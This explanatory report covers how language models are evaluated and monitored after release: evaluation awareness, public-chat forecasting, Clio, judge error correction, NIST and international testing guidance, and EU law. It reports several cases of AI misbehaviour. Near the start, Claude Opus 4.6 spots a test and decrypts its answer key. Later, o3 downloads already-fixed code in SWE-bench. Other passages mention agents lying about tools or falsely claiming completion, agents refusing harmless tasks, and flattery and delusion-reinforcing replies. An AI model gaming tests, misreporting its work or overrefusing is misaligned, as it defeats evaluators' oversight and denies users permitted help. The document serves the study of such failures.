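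Awareness of being tested can also inflate capability scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a report by Coleman on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. After ordinary searches failed, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on 2 of 1,266 problems and tried but failed on another 16.

An evaluator can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects a particular result by running the test twice more, once with more realistic prompts and once with an explicit notice that it is a test. If all three versions give similar results, awareness is unlikely to matter much there. The evidence doesn't support a general correction, such as subtracting a few points from every safety score.

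### Can outsiders do this with public conversations?

Outside evaluators usually can't get a company's private conversations, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in the rewritten replies with those in ChatGPT.

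For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but would often be wrong about which of two similar models is safer. Outsiders can't see the models' reasoning, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error for deceptive behaviour only from 2.5 to 3.1.

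Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six categories they associate with agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that difference, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes these six. But a more robust comparison also found significantly worse forecasts for the agentic categories. This is because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and people in 2023 were not asking chatbots to edit their code for an hour at a time.

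The errors may be even larger for real agents, because Sheahan and Carroll checked the forecasts against ChatGPT, not Codex. It is also unclear how well WildChat works for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to look for misbehaviour in replies from 15 models by four companies. For the 11 models also scored by Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, the two methods gave almost identical rankings. But Petri uses invented scenarios, so this agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches behaviour in use. Only the other companies could check that, by comparing WildChat forecasts with their own traffic.

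A public collection of agent sessions would help more than further analysis of old chats. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) made a small start by collecting 50 Claude Code sessions from fellows at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a safety research group. An automated auditor tried to recreate each session from its first message, and a judge compared the result with the original. Fifty sessions are enough to study whether a test looks realistic, but they would probably not include a failure that affects one session in a thousand.

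## How is a model monitored once people are using it, and how accurate are the counts?

A company with millions of conversations in its production traffic can search them for failures that affect one in a thousand, or even one in a hundred thousand. Nobody can read that much text, so the company relies on samples and automatic graders. When failures are this rare, most of the conversations counted as failures can be grader mistakes, even if the grader is rarely wrong.

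### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The last column gives one possible measurement for each category.

| Category | What it checks | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Weekly accuracy on a fixed set of questions |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Share of requests that fail or take over ten seconds |
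| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and get good answers | Share of users who have to ask the same thing again |
| Security | Whether it withstands attacks and misuse | Share of known attack prompts that get past the filters |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and policies | Share of replies that break a written rule |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people more widely | Change in exam results at schools that adopt it |

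The categories overlap. Large-scale impacts are especially hard to measure because harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one person.

### From a question to an alarm

Suppose a large retailer wants to know how often its assistant promises refunds that the rules don't allow. It could monitor this in eight steps:

1. Choose a question, and define a failure clearly enough for two readers to agree on most cases.
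2. Draw a random sample of replies and record which customers or products it leaves out.
3. Remove names, addresses and other identifying data.
4. Have an LLM judge flag replies that seem to contain the failure.
5. Have people check some flagged and some unflagged replies.
6. Estimate the true failure rate, allowing for the judge's errors.
7. Set the count that will trigger an alarm, before looking at new data.
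8. Act on the alarm. Someone must have the time to investigate and the authority to withdraw a change.

A mistake at the first step, deciding what to look for, can make the later steps useless. According to a New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They weren't yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. A larger sample or a better grader would not have corrected that omission.

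### What each method can find

| Method | Good for finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests rerun on the live system | Changes in the system, since the questions stay the same | Failures on requests outside the test |
| Graded samples of traffic | How common a known failure is | Very rare failures and ones nobody has defined |
| Clustering of conversations | Unexpected uses, and patterns across many accounts | Single events |
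| User ratings | Answers that annoy people | Faults that users don't notice, or like |
| Incident reports | Serious harm, including new kinds | How common the harm is |
| Field studies | Effects on people's work and lives | Changes that come and go before the study ends |

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) reports a small fixed test of a digital receptionist in a financial institution's lobby. The receptionist answered the same 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. Its average score was 23.15 out of 24, but on 14 questions the score differed between languages, once by 9 points. Some of these differences could be random variation, because the receptionist answered each question only once per language. The automatic judge also rated some low-scoring answers "excellent".

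User ratings come only from people who choose to give them. A participant in one of NIST's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. Ratings can also be too favourable, as they were for the flattering version of GPT-4o. Automatic graders can check for problems that users don't report. OpenAI has used AI judges to review millions of conversations, and users apparently couldn't perceive some of the faults the judges found.

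Another workshop participant said that incident reports depend heavily on news coverage, and Rao and colleagues note that each public database has its own criteria for including a case. Collections of troubling chats are also selective. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions. Because the researchers selected delusional users, their results show how chatbots respond to such people but not how many there are.

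### Finding patterns without reading the chats

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model extracts a feature of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
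4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
6. Analysts browse the clusters, which Clio arranges from broad categories to narrow ones.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also found a network of accounts that was generating keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

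Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated Claude's scores as the right answers, so people would need to check individual cases to confirm which system was wrong.

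Clio can't reliably find a single extreme case or prove that something never happens. The published results exclude business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. The ordinary privacy protections are also disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from a local copy of Clio in up to 65% of artificial cases. They argue that Anthropic's later privacy audit doesn't rule out such leaks.

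In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research teams use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each. A team writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the team sees only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The 94% accuracy on artificial topics is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the system will answer a new question.

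### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

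Of every million people who used ChatGPT in a week, about 700 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first column is based on users and the second on messages, so a person who sends one worrying message among a hundred counts fully in the first but very little in the second. In the suicide row, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

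OpenAI explained that its system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. But it published no error rates or margins of error with the figures, so outsiders can't correct the figures for these mistakes.

The same announcement gives three measures of how much a GPT-5 update improved replies in difficult mental-health conversations. In production traffic, replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards became 65% less common than with the August version. In an offline test, such replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. These results don't conflict, because the three measures used different conversations, graders or comparison models. The traffic figure is the most relevant to users, but without the starting rate we can't work out how many bad replies people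 still received. The clinicians' ratings were also an imperfect reference, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI warned that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools would change. In a later update, it noted that signs of risk can be spread across many messages. If it switched from grading single messages to grading whole histories, its count could rise even if users were no more distressed.

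Outsiders have tested the safeguards directly. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The same week, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that alerts meant for parents had not worked. Tests with planned conversations can reveal cases missing from a company's own count, but they can't show how many real teenagers are affected.

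### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the retailer grades 100,000 replies, and 0.1% of them contain a false promise. Its judge catches 90% of those replies (the judge's sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of good replies (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good replies | 500 | 99,400 | 99,900 |
| All replies | 590 | 99,410 | 100,000 |

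The judge flags about 0.59% of replies, and only 15% of the flags are correct. Reporting the flag rate as the failure rate would overstate failures almost sixfold. If failures were as rare as in OpenAI's first row (0.01% of messages), fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. With *f* as the flag rate, *θ* as the true rate, *s* as the sensitivity and *r* as the false-positive rate:

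f = sθ + r(1 − θ)

θ = (f − r) / (s − r)

For the retailer, this gives (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.1%, the true rate. But the retailer has to estimate the judge's error rates, and a small mistake in one of them can make the result badly wrong.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 0.21% |
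| 90% | 0.6% | below zero |

A 10-point error in the sensitivity barely changes the estimate here, while a 0.1-point error in the false-positive rate can double it or produce an impossible value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from a calibration set, which is a collection of replies with trusted labels. Suppose the retailer's set contains 1,000 good replies and the judge wrongly flags five of them. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4%.

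The correction works much better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. On the study's calibration set, the model correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The researchers then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, randomly varying the papers and error rates, so their intervals include uncertainty about the judge. The same judge would be useless for counting the retailer's rare failures, because its 3.2% false-positive rate would produce about 37 false flags for every correct one.

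According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when *s* − *r* is small, that is, when the judge flags good and bad replies at almost the same rate. The paper adds that a company can reuse a calibration set for another model only if the judge makes the same errors on both models' replies. The judge might make different errors if the new model writes longer or more polite replies.

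For rare failures, the retailer would do better to have people read the flags. If they read all 590 and confirm 90, the calculation becomes:

θ = (flag rate × share of flags that are correct) / s = (0.59% × 15.3%) / 0.90 = 0.1%

This no longer requires the false-positive rate, but it still requires the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the ten missed failures are somewhere among 99,410 unflagged replies. The retailer can test the judge on failures it already knows about, but those may be more obvious than the ones the judge misses.

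### When the count is zero

No correction can help if the automatic check never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check meant to block faulty versions flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people confirmed 23 defects in them, including cases where the agent failed to place an order the customer had confirmed.

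The judge's notes had recorded many such problems, with a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it classed 113 of 114 notes about confirmations or the basket as faults of brand voice. The blocking check didn't use these scores and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules. The zero is therefore evidence that the judge was badly connected to the blocking check, not that it can't detect these defects. A program had generated the conversations, with a bias towards difficult ones, so real customers would probably meet fewer defects.

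Human reviewers miss defects too. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 conversations were on both lists.

Even a perfect check can return zero by luck. If failures occur at a rate *θ*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent replies is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *θ* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

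highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 100,000 = 0.003%

If a check finds no failures in 100,000 replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.003%. For a service that sends ten million replies a day, that would be 300 failures a day. If the check catches only 20% of failures, the rate could be as high as 0.015%, or 1,500 failures a day.

### How often should the company check?

Participants in NIST's workshops asked how often to monitor a model and whether "continuous" monitoring really meant continuous. The right frequency depends partly on the number of false alarms, which rises with the number of checks. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a company that checks daily should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes, and one that checks hourly should expect about 438.

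A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the retailer grades 100,000 replies a day and sets its alarm three standard deviations above the usual number of flags. The last column shows the chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

| Check | Usual flags | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
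| Hourly | 25 | 40 | About 20 a year | 2% |
| Daily | 590 | 663 | About one every two years | 74% |
| Weekly | 4,127 | 4,320 | Fewer than one in ten years | Almost 100% |

An hourly check is nearly useless for this failure because each hour contains only about four real cases, but it suits faults that affect many replies at once, such as an outage. The retailer can run both checks, or keep a running total of each day's excess flags so that a small, lasting rise eventually triggers an alarm.

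These figures assume that the flags vary only by chance. Real traffic also changes with holidays, news and sales, so the threshold should reflect how much the count varied in past weeks. A change to the judge can also look like a change in the assistant. If an update raised the judge's false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, it would add about 100 flags a day, slightly more than if real failures doubled. The retailer should therefore run the old and new judges on the same replies before switching.

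Thresholds should also depend on the harm. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a separate maximum probability for each kind of severe failure, so that a company can't use savings elsewhere to offset an unsafe medical answer. For the worst failures, a single confirmed case may justify an investigation.

### Acting on flags when few people may read them

Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more real cases but gives reviewers more to read. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. If the retailer's staff can read 100 flags a day, they will find about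 15 real failures and fall another 490 flags behind each day.

A wrong flag can also harm a user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may revoke access when it detects someone planning violence. When only 15% of flags are correct, most of the users punished by a company that acted on flags automatically would be innocent.

Reading chats to check the flags exposes private information. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these conversations contained sensitive personal details. In Europe, the company that collects such data has a duty to tell users, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

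Privacy rules therefore make it harder to find the cause of an alarm, as Anthropic's engineers learned during the server faults of 2025. The retailer can still narrow the search without reading private messages by comparing flag rates across software versions, servers and languages. If the rise occurs only in Spanish conversations on the newest version, engineers can write their own refund requests in Spanish and try to reproduce the fault. If they can't reproduce it, they may have to ask affected customers for permission to read their conversations.

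## What do current evaluation standards ask for, and should everyone run the same tests?

Official guidance on testing language models is recent and voluntary. On 30 January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of its practices for automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version. An incomplete list of NIST news from early December 2026 includes none.

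In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a second guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for independent evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It built on the NIST draft, so the agreement between the two guides is not independent evidence that their advice is right.

### Testing an update step by step

Suppose the provider of the shop's model releases a new version, and the shop has to decide whether to switch. The Network asks evaluators to start by writing down why they are testing, what they want to measure and what they are leaving out. The shop wants to know how often the assistant's answers about returns follow the written policy. It leaves out tone and speed and counts wrong refund amounts separately. Princeton University researchers, who used a language model to check transcripts from tau-bench,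 found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model they tested.

The next step is to choose the questions. The Network advises evaluators to read some of them, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model saw them in training. In their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues also recommend using a representative set of questions and disclosing the limits of any reused data. The shop draws 1,205 questions at random from three months of customer chats and removes personal details.

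Staff will want to adjust the system prompt to the new version, and they need separate questions for this. The Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests three sets with no overlap:

- two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
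- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning

These percentages rarely suit small tests. If the shop kept a quarter of its old 105 questions for the final score, it would have 26, and a score of 80% would have a standard error of almost 8 points. The Network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of questions usually matters more. The shop wants to detect a fall of 3 points, so it uses 5 questions for the first look, 200 for tuning and 1,000 for the final score.

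The shop then plans two comparisons. In the first, both versions get the old system prompt and the same settings, which shows what customers would experience if the shop switched versions without changing the prompt. In the second, the new version gets a prompt that staff have adapted to it. One LLM judge grades all the replies with the same instructions, and staff check its verdicts on 200 of them.

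The Network recommends small trial runs before the full test, and a comparison with published scores to help detect server faults that weaken the model. The comparison can introduce bias, because evaluators who look for faults only when their score differs from the developer's will tend to agree with the developer. It would be safer to run the same checks whatever the score.

Suppose the final test gives these results:

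| | Correct | Answers that became wrong | Answers that became right | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80.0% | – | – | – |
| New version, old prompt | 77.0% | 65 | 35 | −3.0 (−5.0 to −1.0) |
| New version, adapted prompt | 79.5% | 48 | 43 | −0.5 (−2.4 to 1.4) |

The update makes the assistant worse if the shop leaves its prompt alone, but adapting the prompt recovers most or all of the loss. An evaluator could therefore correctly report either a decline or no detectable change, depending on whether they tested the new version with the original prompt or the adapted one. The comparison using the adapted prompt doesn't show which model is more capable, though, because nobody spent the same effort on a new prompt for the old version.

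Finally, staff read transcripts. In transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, NIST found that OpenAI's o3 had downloaded newer versions of the code it was supposed to repair that already contained the fix. Judged by the score alone, this would have looked like skill. In the shop's test, staff are more likely to find misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. They should read replies from the tuning set while they work on the prompt and leave the final set until the prompt is finished, so that they don't write it to fit the final questions.

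### A record that another evaluator could use

To repeat the shop's test, someone else would need roughly the following.

| Part of the record | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to replace the old version |
| Meaning of the score | Share of returns questions answered in line with the written policy, with a dated copy of that policy |
| Questions | Version number of the file, how staff sampled the chats, and which questions belong to which set |
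| Models | Exact address of each version, provider, interface and test dates |
| Instructions and tools | Full text of both system prompts, and a copy of the order database the assistant could search |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and whether safety filters were on |
| Runs and failures | One run per question; three retries after a failed request, then marked wrong |
| Grading | Judge's exact version and instructions, and how often it agreed with staff |
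| Calculation | Average over questions, with a paired 95% interval |
| Code and logs | Identifier of the exact code version; every request, reply and verdict, labelled as trial, tuning or final |
| Discarded attempts | Every prompt that staff tried, its tuning score and why they dropped it |

People often leave out the last row. Without it, a reader can't tell whether staff tried two prompts or two hundred.

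The shop can't publish everything in the table, because the questions come from private chats. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Canada's AI safety institute has argued for being as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding material that others could misuse. The shop could follow the same principle by publishing its method and letting an auditor see the questions in confidence.

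Even a full record can go out of date. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights organisation, tested language models that recommend homes to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a significant problem in that work, which is that a provider may withdraw the model that serves as judge. The shop can then have a new judge grade the old and new replies together, but only if it has kept the assistant's replies and not just the scores.

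### What the two guides leave out

The shop's test already goes beyond the Network's guide, which is for evaluators who use existing tests on models. The shop wrote its own test and ran it on a deployed system. The guide also excludes agents, deliberate attacks, propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results. NIST's draft covers agents and reporting, but only for automated benchmarks. Neither document covers monitoring after release.

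Some of this guidance is in development. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems, and UK AISI reports that the Network plans to turn to agents next. In November 2026, NIST opened a draft on uplift studies, another excluded type of test, for comment until 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The British medical trial was an uplift study.

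The Princeton University researchers' more basic complaint is that NIST's draft concentrates on what models can do. They want evaluators to treat reliability as a separate objective with four parts: whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with changed conditions, predicts its own failures and avoids severe ones. The draft presents the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement.

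Whether to add new questions or repeat the same ones depends on the purpose of the test. New questions usually do more to make an average score precise, but repeated runs are needed to show whether the assistant gives the same customer the same answer twice. The Princeton researchers point out that 90% accuracy may be enough when an employee checks each answer but far too low when the agent acts alone. An assistant that issues refunds without approval therefore needs repeated runs.

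### What happened when several institutes ran the same tests

Members of the Network have carried out three joint exercises. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested one open model, Llama-3.1 405B. For the mathematics test GSM8K, all three put eight solved examples in the prompt, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was then called, reported these results:

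| Institute | GSM8K, accuracy | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

By exchanging code and logs, the teams traced the GSM8K differences to how their software extracted answers and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. Correcting this moved Singapore's score by 6.3 points, more than ten times the margins of error that the other two institutes reported. The teams found the cause because they had documented their choices and kept the outputs.

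The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. Debugging therefore could not have closed the gap in their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on the second exercise, which tested the safety of two open models in ten languages in 2025, using over 6,000 translated prompts. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists three lessons from the exercise: grading is inherently subjective, translations are imperfect and automatic grading has limits. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026),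 Kenya graded the answers in Kiswahili but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The exercise therefore brought in valuable language skills, but it couldn't show whether ten institutes working separately would have reached the same scores.

The third exercise tested agents that use tools, and one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports about 1,500 tasks in this part. The sources listed in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) add up to only 158 different tasks, so most of the 1,500 are translations. A pass rate of 40% on 158 tasks has a standard error of 3.9 points, which makes small differences between languages hard to interpret.

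The pass rate in English was about 40%, but the failures included more than dangerous behavior. Seah and colleagues also failed an agent for refusing a harmless task and, in one group of tasks, for being technically unable to use its tools. Someone who knew only the label "safety" could easily mistake a clumsy or overcautious agent for a harmful one.

Two LLM judges disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages they were more lenient. These figures count only disagreements over pass or fail, so a judge that rated a harmful task as completed counted as agreeing with a person who rated it as partly completed. UK AISI concludes that such judges can't yet replace people for grading agents. The exercise took place in 2025, so newer judges may do better, but an evaluator would have to check.

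In the other part, on cybersecurity, the institutes changed one setting at a time. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other was largely unaffected, so using the same temperature for both could favour one of them. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The agents also encountered faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A stronger agent would probably have worked around these faults, but they may still have made the scores too low.

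### Should everyone run the same tests?

Common tests would make scores easier to compare and let people repeat a result they doubted. They would also let organisations pool evidence about rare failures. Suppose 20 companies each check 5,000 replies for the same failure and find none. Each company alone can rule out only a failure rate above about 0.06%, but their combined results can rule out an average rate above about 0.003%. This works only if all 20 define the failure in the same way and their graders would notice it.

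One objection to a shared prompt is that it can understate a model's ability. If all three institutes had used the British prompt for SQuAD2.0, they might have agreed on a score of about 73, even though the same model scored almost 83 with the American prompt. Their agreement would have made the lower score look more certain without making it a better estimate of the model's ability.

Developers may also train models to do well on a test that everyone uses. NFHA warns that evaluation frameworks often become targets, so whatever they omit is likely to receive less attention. Keeping the questions private helps prevent developers from training on them directly, but it doesn't stop them from concentrating on the skills and formats that a well-known test rewards.

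General tests can also miss harm in a particular use. NFHA was looking for racial steering, in which an adviser directs buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of the buyers' race, and it argues that existing benchmarks were not built to detect this. Its automatic scoring also missed invented content and faults in the prompt template, which people found by auditing the raw data. The letter gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often the models steered buyers, but it makes a good case that a housing agency can learn little about discrimination from a high score on a general test.

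NFHA and the 17 organisations that co-signed its letter want NIST to add civil-rights tests, results for each protected group, and monitoring after release in fields such as housing and lending. Much of this could be standardised even if the test questions differed by field. For example, a housing agency and a bank could both send their models pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's apparent race, and report the results in the same format.

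NIST has also been developing more flexible methods. In a pilot programme called ARIA, NIST (2025) combined model tests, deliberate attacks and trials with human testers. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon that evaluators can adapt to each application.

To address the dispute, the Network recommends using the same grading throughout each comparison, but using the same prompts and settings only where the purpose requires it. The shop followed this rule when it used the same judge but tested the new version with two prompts.

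The rule answers the objection about prompts well, but the joint exercises expose two weaknesses in it. First, settings and grading can be hard to separate. A token limit is a setting, yet in the GSM8K test it affected whether the software found an answer to grade. Second, the same judge can treat languages differently. If it is more lenient in Korean than in French, comparisons will be misleading unless evaluators measure its errors separately in each language.

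The rule also does little for the housing agency, whose problem is that the available tests ask the wrong questions.

### Reporting formats, shared software and hidden questions

Evaluators can share parts of the process without all running the same test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for developers who report whether their models could help someone cause chemical or biological harm. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three developers' reports from spring 2025. The developers wrote them before STREAM existed, so the comparison can show gaps in reporting at that time but not whether anyone has adopted the checklist.

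While STREAM is meant for people writing and reading reports, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common data format and a public collection of results, so that software could find every score for a model and compare the settings used to produce them. Its dozens of contributors include people from EleutherAI, which maintains one of the main testing libraries, and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. That suggests people who build testing tools are interested, but it isn't evidence that AI companies submit their results.

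There is better evidence that people use Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI made freely available in April 2024. The institutes used it alongside Singapore's Moonshot in their first joint exercise, and the Network's guide recommends both. But both programs come from members of the Network, so this is weak evidence of use elsewhere. Shared software can prevent coding mistakes and record every reply automatically. Teams still have to choose the prompt and the token limit, and two teams using Inspect can get different scores if they choose differently.

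NIST keeps test questions hidden to prevent models from being trained on them. NIST (2026) set out its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme on 24 July 2026. Organisations contribute unpublished data and an accompanying task, and developers submit models (Defense One, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST tests every model in an isolated environment with the same data, measures and scoring.

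AITE is voluntary and still small. Its first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it can't yet help a shop choose a customer-service model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first of four phases accepts only a limited number of outside models, and that NIST has warned against drawing strong conclusions from early results. NIST's *AITE* page lists August 2026 as the start of testing, but no results appear to be public yet.

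Hidden questions also make a test harder for outsiders to check. The Princeton University researchers found that wrong answer keys in tau-bench made some agents look overconfident, because the test marked them down for correct answers. When they used only verified tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. If one of AITE's answer keys contains similar errors, NIST and the organisation that supplied the data will have to find them.

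## What does the law require after a model is released?

The guidance from NIST and the International Network is voluntary, but some laws require companies to monitor their models after release or to report harm. As of 6 December 2026, none of the European and American rules covered here requires the company behind an ordinary assistant to measure the assistant's accuracy and tell users when it falls. The rules deal with catastrophic risks, serious harm and a list of sensitive uses, and the EU has just postponed its most detailed requirements until at least December 2027.

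### Models and systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for the systems that companies build with them. A system is high-risk if its maker intends it for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Under the Act, the provider of a model or system is the company that develops it and markets it under its own name.

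Most assistants aren't high-risk. An ordinary chatbot has to tell people they are talking to a machine, but the Act doesn't regulate its accuracy. The European Commission says in its FAQ that changes to a system over time have, in principle, no legal consequences unless the system is high-risk.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Article 53 requires providers to keep a technical file on each model, including its test results, and to show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model up-to-date information about its capabilities and limits. The article sets no deadline for updating either document and doesn't prescribe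 specific tests. Some open models are exempt from both duties.

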